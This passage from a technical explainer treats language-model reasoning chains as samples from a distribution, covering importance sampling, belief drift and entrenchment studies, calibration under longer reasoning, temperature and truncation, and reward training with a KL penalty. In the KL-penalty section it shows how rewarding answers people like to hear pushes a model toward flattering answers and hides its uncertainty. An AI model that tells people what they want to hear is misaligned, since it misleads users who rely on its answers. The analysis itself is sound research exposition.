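Whether a model can recover depends on the kind of error. If it writes "17 times 24 is 391", multiplying again will expose the mistake. But if it treats a question about manners as a legal one, that framing contains no false statement for a later step to catch, and even P would continue within it. The reply to LeCun is therefore strong for calculation errors and much weaker for a wrong framing.

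### Reweighting chains from the wrong distribution

If a program can compute how probable each finished chain is under P, it can correct the errors of Q after sampling. It gives each chain the weight P(z)/Q(z) and takes a weighted average, a method called importance sampling. For the model that opens 95% of its chains with manners, those chains get a weight of 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, and chains about law get 0.3/0.05, or 6. Among 1,000 chains, about 855 manners chains and 10 law chains end in "yes". Their weights add up to 630 and 60, and dividing their sum by the total weight of 1,000 gives the correct 0.69.

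The program only needs a score proportional to the probabilities under P, because dividing by the total weight cancels the unknown constant.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting, roughly exp(KL(P‖Q)) samples are enough for importance sampling and fewer are not. This is because a typical chain from P has a weight of about exp(KL(P‖Q)), which means that Q produces it that many times less often than P does.

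| Total divergence | Number of chains, roughly |
|---|---|
| 2 nats | 7 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 20 nats | 490 million |

If each step adds the same divergence, doubling the length of a chain squares the number of chains that reweighting requires. Reweighting can correct the 2,000-step chain with 2 nats of divergence in the first table, but with five times the divergence per step, it requires tens of thousands of chains for one question.

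These figures are thresholds on a logarithmic scale, and a precise estimate takes more samples. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper bound, one of the error terms shrinks to a tenth only at 10,000 times the threshold, though they say they did not try to make their bounds tight. For chains of 100 two-way choices, where one option has a probability of 0.5 under Q and 0.7 under P, the threshold is about 3,700 chains, but the typical variation in the logarithm of the weights blurs it by a factor of about 50 in either direction. The traditional rule, based on the variance of the estimate, would require 2.8 million chains. In some problems the variance is infinite while the KL divergence is finite, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, and the threshold still applies.

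With too few chains, the result can look reliable but be badly wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a yes-or-no property that nearly every small sample from Q shows in all of its chains, but that almost no chain from P has when the weights cluster around their typical value. The weighted estimate of the property's frequency is then 100%, while its true frequency under P is close to zero. Dividing by the total weight hides the problem, because the weights then add up to 1 even if the sample contains none of the chains that P typically produces.

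The threshold is different for rare outcomes, and an error in Q can even be useful. For estimating an outcome's probability to within a small fraction of its value, the relevant divergence is between Q and P restricted to chains with that outcome. The framing discussed earlier has probability 1 in 10,000 under P and 1 in 10 under Q. If Q is otherwise correct, the threshold is only about 10 chains, compared with 10,000 when sampling from P itself. A model that produces a rare framing far too often can therefore be good for measuring how rare the framing should be, although its answers would be dangerous to rely on. Beh and colleagues found the exact condition for such estimates to converge. The number of samples must be large compared with the weight of a typical chain that has the outcome, divided by the outcome's probability. Here the weight is 0.001 and the probability is 0.0001, which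 gives 10.

All of this requires a score for P, and nobody has one for an ideal reasoner. For the posterior over chains that Hu and colleagues aimed for, the joint probability of a chain and the correct answer can serve as the score. But if only one chain in 10,000 leads to the correct answer, the divergence is at least 9.2 nats, and reweighting takes at least roughly 10,000 chains for each question. This is a reason to train a better sampler instead, as Hu and colleagues did, which moves much of the computation from each question into training. In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also treat written reasoning as sampling from a latent distribution and look for more efficient samplers.

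## Do a model's beliefs move predictably along its own chains?

Researchers can compare a model's beliefs with each other, but they can't score a chain against an ideal reasoner. Every next-token model is coherent with its own Q, so a test can find a violation only if it measures something the chain rule doesn't guarantee.

In one such test, the researcher interrupts the chain after some step by adding "Answer:" or asking for a probability, then records the reply. The interruption changes the text the model conditions on, so these early replies may differ predictably from the model's final answers, and so forecast them poorly, even if its sampling is faultless.

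Researchers can also have the model answer repeatedly in one text and compare the first answer with later ones. They must assume that the answers are exchangeable, as coin tosses are. If the answers then drift, Q is a poor model of exchangeable data. To find out which belief is wrong, researchers need outcomes or a problem whose correct posterior they can calculate.

### Invented coin tosses and patients

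Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model generates the other 50 results one at a time, treating each as real when it generates the next. Since the order of patients is irrelevant, the model's forecast for patient 100 should, on average, match its forecast for patient 51. If it doesn't, the model has drawn new conclusions from data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

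They tested this with coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Each model read 50 tosses and continued the list with 25 or 100 more, over many runs. They checked whether the share of heads across runs stayed the same at every position. A list that starts at random and then repeats the previous toss 90% of the time would pass this check, because half the tosses at every position are heads. But after a head in such a list, the next toss is heads with probability 0.9, while the toss ten places later is heads with probability of only about 0.55. They therefore also checked whether each toss predicted the next one better than it predicted later ones.

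With 25 invented tosses, most models stayed within the range of a standard Bayesian model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, the models failed more often. On numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list that described in words whether each patient had a symptom and a disease.

Falck and colleagues expected long runs to fail, by the same arithmetic as LeCun's argument. A model with a 0.5% chance of abandoning the pattern at each step has a 39% chance of abandoning it within 100 steps.

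The models are old and the tasks are artificial. What a failure means also depends on the standard of correctness. For example, people who make up coin tosses tend to alternate too often, so a perfect model of their made-up lists would fail the second check.

### Answering one question a hundred times

Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted the model for 100 answers to the same question, each drawn independently from its own probabilities. Since every answer is a single letter, they could read the probabilities of all the options directly from the model.

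On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt included five *seed answers*, which the same model gave in separate calls with an ordinary prompt. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. They also point out that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

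They treat the distribution that emerges from a long run as the model's settled belief. Without seed answers, this belief was much less accurate than an ordinary answer:

| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Ordinary answer | Long run, no seeds | Long run, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU (mixed subjects) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

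The unusual prompt may account for part of the loss. Still, a belief that has stopped changing can be worse than the one the model would have given immediately.

To remove the drift without seeds, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a *self-consistency loss*. Let pk(a) be the average probability that the model's k-th answer from now is a, given the text so far. For positions j < k, the loss is the average of

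− the sum over all answers a of pk(a) × log pj(a).

Training holds pk fixed, so earlier distributions move towards later ones and not the reverse. It uses only the next six answers, where most of the drift occurs. Kim and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between the distributions at any two positions is at most ε, the departure from a martingale is at most a constant times √ε. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. In their experiments, training greatly reduced the drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

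The training had a less regular effect on calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, this error was 0.107 for ordinary answers and 0.067 after training, with five seeds. On AI2-ARC, it fell from 0.125 to 0.085 with five seeds but rose to 0.194 with one. On CommonsenseQA, using five seeds without the training reduced the drift but raised the error to 0.197.

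In an appendix, Kim and colleagues apply the idea to written reasoning. OLMo-3.1-32B wrote a series of complete solutions to each of 50 school mathematics problems and 50 graduate-level science questions. The researchers converted each solution into a vector, averaged the vectors at each position over several runs, and compared each average with the one five positions later. These averages differed most at the start of the series and became more similar as it went on, and seed solutions sped this up. The experiment compares whole solutions, so it doesn't follow a belief through the steps of one chain. Two average vectors can also be similar when the answers differ.

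### Entrenchment within one chain

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, do follow beliefs through a chain. They record the probability of a fixed answer before and after each step and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β0 + β1 × belief before the step + error.

The slope β1 is the Martingale Score. If beliefs form a martingale, the score is zero apart from sampling noise. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to gain more, or lose less, than lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, one step widens the gap between beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 from 0.60 to 0.66 on average.

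They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of questions: forecasts, opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, under three different prompts. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations with step-by-step reasoning. Averaging their published scores over models and prompts gives:

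| | Step by step | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 0.14 |

For step-by-step reasoning on paper decisions, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, which matches the average of the absolute scores. They conclude from a regression that debate reduces entrenchment, but on paper decisions the average score was higher with debate. Prompting the models to doubt their prior opinions made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained for long reasoning, had significantly less entrenchment than the others.

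Higher scores went with worse accuracy on forecasts. Combinations with a score near zero had a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that results from always saying 50%, while those with a score of about 0.04 did worse than that. The relationship held when He and colleagues controlled for model and prompt, but it is a correlation, and they did not establish it for paper decisions. They suggest acceptance decisions may be too noisy a standard.

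A judge, usually GPT-4o, provided the measured beliefs, rather than the model that wrote the chain. The judge saw all the steps at once and gave its own probability after each one. The score therefore measures how a chain changes a reader's beliefs. Two people and three other models gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but one-sided text might persuade all of these readers.

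Altered sampling may also contribute. He and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always selects the most likely token. If a model always opened the ladder question with manners, its belief would move from 0.69 to 0.9 every time. But Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at a temperature of 1 and had positive scores in all nine of its step-by-step combinations, so low temperature can't be the whole explanation.

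### Comparing a model with Bayes' rule

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, began with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5. At those prices, it would pay 1.10 for two contracts that together always return 1. They looked for such contradictions in 30 forecasting scenarios. When they asked for each probability in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the scenarios. When they asked for all the probabilities in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

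The difference probably comes from self-conditioning, since in one chat the model could read its earlier figures and make the later ones fit. This doesn't improve the first figure, so the figures can all agree with one another even if the first was a poor guess.

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update on evidence. In one task, the model identifies an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Its beliefs are compared with the posterior implied by its own probabilities for each answer, so this task tests only consistency. The other task, ProteinWorld, is an invented science in which the model classifies a protein through experiments. The prompt includes all the probabilities, so a program can calculate the correct posterior. The error is the KL divergence from that posterior to the model's stated beliefs.

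When five open models had to answer without reasoning, they diverged from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence in both tasks. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did when it chose its own questions or experiments. Three of the models have a reasoning mode, which greatly reduced the errors. With it on, their divergence was close to zero in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal reasoner. In the animal game, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

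A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up simulation results and continued from them. These results were sampled steps like any others, but they didn't follow the correct distribution, so the model's posterior was far off. When the model could run Python, its divergence from the correct posterior fell to nearly zero.

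In both tasks, the model updates on evidence from outside its own text. Good results therefore show that a model can apply Bayes' rule by reasoning, but they don't show that its beliefs stay the same when it reasons without new evidence.

### Longer reasoning and calibration

Even a correct sampler looks overconfident when its confidence comes from a single chain. In the ladder example, 70% of chains end in "yes" with a confidence of 0.9, and 30% end in "no" with a confidence of 0.8, for an average of 0.87. But "yes" is right 69% of the time whichever framing the model sampled, so its answers are right only 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 57.6% of the time. Answering "yes" with a confidence of 0.69 before reasoning would have been perfectly calibrated. This doesn't violate the martingale property, which applies to the probability of a fixed answer, not to confidence in whichever answer leads.

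Several studies have found that overconfidence grows with reasoning. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident experts were in scientific claims. It measured overconfidence against the experts' confidence, not against whether the claims were true. As the limit on reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overconfidence on climate statements grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points. On a data set from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, it grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points with 320 tokens.

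*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because all the answers were wrong, this error is the average confidence, and the comparison leaves out any justified rise in confidence on questions the models got right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also reports that confidence grew faster than correctness in small models on questions designed to trap reasoning. It cautions that the evidence varies with model size.

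The main contrary evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with versions not trained for long reasoning, on six sets of questions. Each model output its confidence as one of ten bands. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including some in which they were less accurate.

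Yoon and colleagues also interrupted chains at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed over the course of the chain, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily. The other models' calibration showed no consistent trend, and in some it got worse.

To find out which parts of the chain helped, they edited the chains of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer again:

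| Chain, on the TriviaQA factual questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 |

When the chain contained only the argument for the final answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no chain. Its confidence therefore depended on reading its own earlier doubts. Making a model reason longer by adding "Wait" didn't consistently improve calibration.

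The studies' results differ partly because they changed different things. *Don't Think Twice!* and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* let the same model reason longer or with more effort, while Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models with different training. Reward training can change how a model states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing ordinary models three examples of slow reasoning, which leaves the weights unchanged. With these examples, GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

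*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that among chains of different natural lengths, longer ones had lower accuracy and stated confidence. Models tend to write longer chains on harder questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Beyond 10,000 tokens, calibration worsened modestly in small models, while DeepSeek R1 stayed better calibrated and its confidence fell more sharply.

The ladder example suggests why the content of a chain matters more than its length. A chain that develops only the manners framing ends at 0.9. A chain that also covers the legal framing can combine the two and end close to 0.69, so part of the averaging over chains happens within a single chain.

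### Which belief was right

A violation of the martingale property can be a sign that reasoning is working. Suppose a model starts with 95% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 75% of them. If its answers stay the same and its final confidence is calibrated, that confidence must fall by 20 percentage points on average. This fall is predictable, so the beliefs are not a martingale, but it corrects the model's initial overconfidence.

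A positive Martingale Score is just as ambiguous. Suppose forecasts that start at 0.6 always end at 0.8, and forecasts that start at 0.4 always end at 0.2. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second come true, the initial forecasts were too close to 0.5, and reasoning improved the expected Brier score by 0.04. If the shares are 60% and 40%, reasoning made it worse by 0.04. The beliefs moved the same way in both cases, so we need the outcomes to tell whether reasoning helped.

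The self-consistency loss trains a model to start with its expected belief after reasoning, which would remove the predictable movement. If the later belief is the mistaken one, the model becomes coherent but holds the mistaken belief from the start.

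## Sampling rules and reward training that change the distribution

The exact result applies when each token is drawn with the probability the model has learned for it. Deployed models rarely sample from the distribution they learned in pretraining, because the software may adjust the probabilities before each draw and developers usually train the model further with rewards for good answers. The chain rule then holds for the altered distribution but guarantees nothing about the pretraining distribution.

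### Temperature and truncation

The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and T = 0.5 squares them before rescaling. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always taking that token is called greedy decoding.

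Suppose a single token settles the framing of the ladder question. At T = 0.5, the manners framing has probability

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845.

The averaging identity then fails, and sampling more chains doesn't remove the error. If the program averages the unaltered probability of "yes" after each chain's framing, 0.9 or 0.2, it gets 0.79 instead of 0.69. If it instead samples the answer, also at T = 0.5, 84% of chains end in "yes".

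But temperature acts on tokens, and a framing may have many possible first tokens. Suppose a discussion of manners can start with any of seven words, each with probability 0.1, while a legal discussion always starts with the same word, which has probability 0.3. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. Manners then has a total weight of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and law has 0.09, so the share of manners falls from 70% to 44%. The same temperature can make the likelier framing more or less common, depending on how many ways there are to word it.

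Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This can protect against rare framings. If the revenge framing depends on one token with a probability of 1%, top-p at 0.95 will usually exclude it. But if the chain reaches that framing through two tokens with a probability of 10% each, top-p keeps both, because it never removes more than 5% of the total probability at a step.

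Even a small loss of probability at each step compounds over a long chain. If truncation removes 0.5% at every step, only 0.7% of the chains the model would otherwise write are still possible after 1,000 steps. Many of the lost chains differ from the surviving ones only in wording. But if truncation removes every chain that uses a particular framing, reweighting the samples can't restore that framing, because none of them contains it.

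DeepSeek released R1 with a default temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page repeats DeepSeek's advice to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use, according to its *Release Notes*.

Users have less control over sampling in newer models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0, and starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores users' temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default value of these settings. A user's error message in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction on temperature. According to Together AI, DeepSeek recommends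 a temperature and top-p of 1.0 for V4 Pro. Low temperature is therefore becoming a less common source of distortion, although providers' defaults may still include some truncation.

### Sharpening each step or the whole chain

Squaring probabilities, or raising them to any power above 1, sharpens a distribution by favouring what was already likely. But sharpening each step gives a different result from sharpening whole chains. For example, framing A might have probability 0.6 and lead to three equally likely answers, while framing B has probability 0.4 and leads to only one.

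| | Learned probability | Squared step by step | Squared as a whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with any one of its answers | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| B with its only answer | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| A in total | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Step-by-step sharpening compares 0.6 with 0.4 and favours A. Whole-chain sharpening compares three chains of 0.2 with one of 0.4 and favours B. For a power α, the weights of a first step are

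- step by step: (the sum of Q over all chains that start with this step)^α;
- whole chain: the sum of Q^α over all chains that start with this step.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods produce different distributions. They argue that whole-chain sharpening suits reasoning better because a likely first step may lead only to many unlikely continuations.

Sampling from the whole-chain version is difficult because the rescaling requires a sum over all chains. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position in it, rewrites everything from there on, then decides whether to keep the result. If the rewrites come from Q and α is 2, it keeps the new version with probability Q(new) / Q(old), or always if this ratio is above 1. In the example, it always keeps a rewrite that changes an A chain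 to B, and keeps one that changes B to an A chain half the time. After many rewrites, the current draft is B with probability 0.57.

For real problems, they set α to 4, extended the chain in blocks of 192 tokens and made ten rewriting attempts after each block. They compared this with GRPO, a common method of reward training, which they applied to mathematics problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

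| | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-chain sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Much of the improvement came from low temperature alone. Whole-chain sharpening added another 4 to 6 percentage points but required almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster for the same target, with comparable accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few decision points where the next token is very uncertain, so its sampler concentrates its rewriting there.

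The method has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10%, no more than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it may have a high probability even when the reasoning makes no progress.

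Whole-chain sharpening also penalizes answers that have many possible explanations. If A's three continuations all explained the same answer, that answer would have a learned probability of 0.6, but the method would still favour B's answer. Sharpening each answer's total probability, as in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, would give A's answer a probability of 0.69.

### Why low temperature can trap a chain in a loop

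In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a chain as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, but the looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its chains, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

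OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its chains under greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that matched its teacher's distribution exactly would not loop more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore identify errors in the learned distribution as a key cause of looping, which low temperature makes worse.

One experiment trained small transformers on walks through a graph. At a junction with five exits, the training walks took the exit towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell the exits apart gives each one a probability of 0.14, a fifth of 0.7, so the jump is the most likely single move. It jumps back 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 48% at 0.5, 81% at 0.25, and always under greedy decoding. The trained transformer reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs,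 compared with the 20% expected from picking an exit at random.

Raising the temperature lets the chain escape but doesn't teach the model which exit is right. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong exits, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

Self-conditioning explains only part of the looping. In another experiment, the training walks took each of the five exits with equal probability, but the model developed slight, lasting preferences. Its most probable move was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, and its second most probable move was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never selects the second most probable move, so the model can't have been copying that preference from its own past moves.

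Once a loop has started, self-conditioning does strengthen it. When Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training walks an endless loop, the model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. This inference is correct given the training text. Suppose ordinary walks jump back with probability 0.3 each time, and one walk in a thousand always jumps back. After six jumps in a row, the walk is more likely than not to be an endless loop. With unaltered sampling, fewer than two walks in a thousand would open with six jumps. If greedy decoding forces the jumps, every walk opens that way, and the model treats them as evidence that the text is a loop. The conditional probabilities are right, but the altered sampling has produced a context that should almost never occur.

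### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reward training changes the learned probabilities themselves. The model writes many chains, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring chains more likely. Let r(z) be the score of a chain z, whose last step is the answer. Suppose reward training starts from the best case, where pretraining has already reached P.

Training for the average score alone would leave only the highest-scoring chain, even if the score perfectly captured what people want, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. A widely used remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. The new distribution π then maximises

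(the mean of r(z) over z drawn from π) − β × KL(π‖P),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(z) = P(z) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(z) = β log[π*(z)/P(z)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(z) in the objective cancels P and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore P times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form. GFlowNet training can target the same distribution with a different loss.

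Whole-chain sharpening is the special case where a chain's reward r is its own log probability under P. Then exp(r/β) is P to the power 1/β, and the optimum is proportional to P to the power 1 + 1/β. Karan and Du's α of 4 corresponds to a β of one third.

Now suppose that people who ask about a broken ladder like to hear that the neighbour should pay, so "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0:

| β | Probability of "yes" | Probability of the manners framing |
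|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | over 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The score depends only on the answer, but training also changes the framing, because a chain about manners is more likely to end in "yes". A reader sees an argument from manners to payment but cannot tell from it that the reward for "yes" made the model more likely to open with manners.

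### A posterior, but not a belief

Korbak and colleagues call π* a posterior because it follows from Bayes' rule. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change π*, so one can shift the scores until the highest is zero. Then exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, and can serve as the probability that a chain gets approval. Conditioning P on approval gives

P(z | approved) = P(z) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z,

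which is π*. With β = 0.5 in the ladder example, this is the distribution that would result if someone sampled from P, kept every "yes" chain, and kept 13.5% of the "no" chains at random.

The approval is not evidence about the neighbour, because nobody has approved anything when the model starts to write, and a reader's wish to hear "yes" doesn't make "yes" more likely to be right. A chain drawn from π* is therefore a sample of what an approved text would contain. Its steps follow from one another with the correct conditional probabilities under π*, but 94% of chains end in "yes", while the probability of "yes" under P is still 69%. A rating from someone who has read the answer also appears to be the kind of training signal that Bengio and colleagues rule out for Scientist AI, since it rewards the answer's effect on a person.

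Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose "yes" is right for 69% of such questions, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average score is 0.69 for "yes" and 0.31 for "no". With β = 0.1, the optimal model answers "yes" 99% of the time, which hides its uncertainty as a majority vote would.

Reward training can also make a rare framing common. If chains with a certain framing all score d higher than the others, the odds of that framing rise by a factor of exp(d/β). A framing with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes as likely as all the others together when d is 9.2 times β. A penalty of the same size would make it about 10,000 times rarer. Training can therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on which framings score higher.

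Real training may not reach π*. Korbak and colleagues note that a neural network may be unable to represent it exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The formula therefore indicates which chains training favours, but developers can't use it to calculate the final probabilities.

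### Checking and backtracking

A model that has moved away from the text distribution may be closer to an ideal reasoner. Reward training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 49.6% to 78.5%, which is an improvement by any standard based on truth.

Reward training can also strengthen a model's ability to correct itself. Suppose a model makes an error in 20% of its chains, then notices and repairs 10% of those errors. If a correct final answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β is 0.25, the odds of a repair after an error rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. At the optimum, the model makes an error in about 3% of its chains and repairs 86% of those errors.

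Imitating ordinary text teaches a model to recover from mistakes less reliably, partly because writers usually delete their failed attempts before publishing. Reward training uses reasoning chains the model wrote itself, so it includes the model's own mistakes and rewards recovery from them. This may be one reason models trained to reason at length are misled less by their earlier errors than other models are.

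The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't create a behaviour that the model never shows. Experiments in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) are consistent with this. A model's gains from reward training depended on whether it already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals or reason backwards from the goal. In Countdown, the number puzzle used for the tests, checking and backtracking mattered most. Models that lacked these habits improved significantly after a little fine-tuning introduced them.

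That fine-tuning is a form of imitation, so imitation can teach these habits when the examples contain them. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes training data in which a partly correct solution is followed by a wrong step and then a special token that makes the program go back. A model trained on such examples can learn to recognise the error and return to an earlier point.

Rewarding a model for checking its reasoning works best when a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics or programming. For the ladder question, no answer key records whether the person meant manners or law. Unless the score reflects the model's choice between the two in some other way, training doesn't encourage the model to reconsider it.

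## What happens when a model's own mistakes are in its context

Pretraining gives a model no practice on its own mistakes, because every prefix comes from a document that someone else wrote. In use, the prefix also contains the model's own output, including its errors. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, because training has exposed the model only to other writers' prefixes. Reward training does let a model practise on its own mistakes, and in 2015 Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, so that a model would learn to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them. In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues described how one hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can lead to more.

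The error bounds discussed earlier allow for a learner that errs at every step after its first mistake. Experiments can show whether language models come close to this.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task in which each step is easy. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

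All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, half of its runs would have gone 68 turns without a mistake.

Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors in the total can't explain the drop. The cause could be the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

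Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use "self-conditioning" only for this second effect, although a model can condition on its own output without harm.

Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

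Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in annotated records of failures by language-model agents. They saw a resemblance in roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Nobody controlled the agents' histories, so these records can't show that the early mistakes caused the later ones.

### Predicting a careless writer

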